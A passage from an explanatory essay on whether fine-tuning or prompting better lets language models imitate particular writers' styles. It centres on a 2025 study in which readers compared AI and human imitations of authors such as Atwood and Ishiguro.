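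That study didn't measure how much of the success came from the training, because participants never saw answers from a model that had only a prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared training with prompting alone. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. The prompt named the author, described their style, gave 20 sample excerpts and specified what the new excerpt should contain.

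Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 of the living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages the test was based on. Readers then compared an AI excerpt with a human one without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt, as calculated from the study's odds ratios.

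| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios for trained writers judging style sound more dramatic, at 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 after fine-tuning. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's, so it is the square of the odds of choosing the AI's. A ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to choosing the AI's excerpt a little less than three times as often as the human's.

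The two groups of readers disagreed about the prompted models, and the trained writers' judgments of style probably deserve more weight. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the style of these excerpts was 0.58 among the trained writers and 0.10 among the 516 general readers. If readers hardly agree about which excerpt sounds more like Atwood, their average preference doesn't reveal much about her style.

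Unlike Gemini 3 Pro's reviews, the fine-tuned excerpts don't seem to have won by copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked them for passages repeated from the training text and found none. The excerpts also scored only 0.16 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, for overlap with the authors' original passages.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The AI competed against creative-writing students who were also imitating the authors, and it is easier to beat a student at sounding like Atwood than to match Atwood. Each fine-tuned model produced only one excerpt, so the fine-tuning results rest on 30 short texts. The prompted excerpts came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned excerpts came from versions of one model imitating 30. But a change from 29% to 74% is too large for these differences to explain easily, and the AI won more than half of the style comparisons for 29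 of the 30 authors.

### Is the prompt the limit?

For the published authors, the prompt included the author's name and 20 excerpts, so it is hard to attribute the gap to uncertainty about whom to imitate. Nearly all that remained in the earlier bound on the gap was the model's error about how that author writes.

The error could mean that GPT-4o had learned too little about the author's prose and that fine-tuning helped by teaching it more. It could also mean that GPT-4o had learned the style well enough but still wrote in the assistant's voice, in which case fine-tuning helped mainly by weakening that voice. The second explanation is plausible because developers have trained large models on huge collections of books, and GPT-4o's training data very probably included some of these authors.

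Two of the study's findings favour the second explanation. Training on more of an author's text didn't produce better imitations, although it should help if the model lacks knowledge. The trained writers also tended to reject prompted excerpts that read like AI writing, partly because of their clichés, but fine-tuning largely removed this effect. Neither finding is conclusive, and a better test would be to fine-tune a model on other novelists' books and then prompt it to imitate Atwood. If it did as well as the model trained on her own work, the assistant's voice would have been the main obstacle.

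A model usually knows little or nothing about how an ordinary person writes, so it has to learn this from the samples. Samples do help, as Wang and colleagues' results on emails and blogs show. But ten samples did not work noticeably better than two, which suggests that a shortage of samples isn't the main limit. The models seem to use the samples poorly, and the detailed instructions that Gupta and Ishihara added made little difference to this.

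Fine-tuning might also work for ordinary people, but the results for novelists don't show how much text it would need. Judging by the price Chakrabarty and colleagues give, their cheapest training run processed nearly 900,000 tokens, possibly counting some text more than once. Forty letters from a grandmother, at 300 words each, come to about 17,000 tokens.
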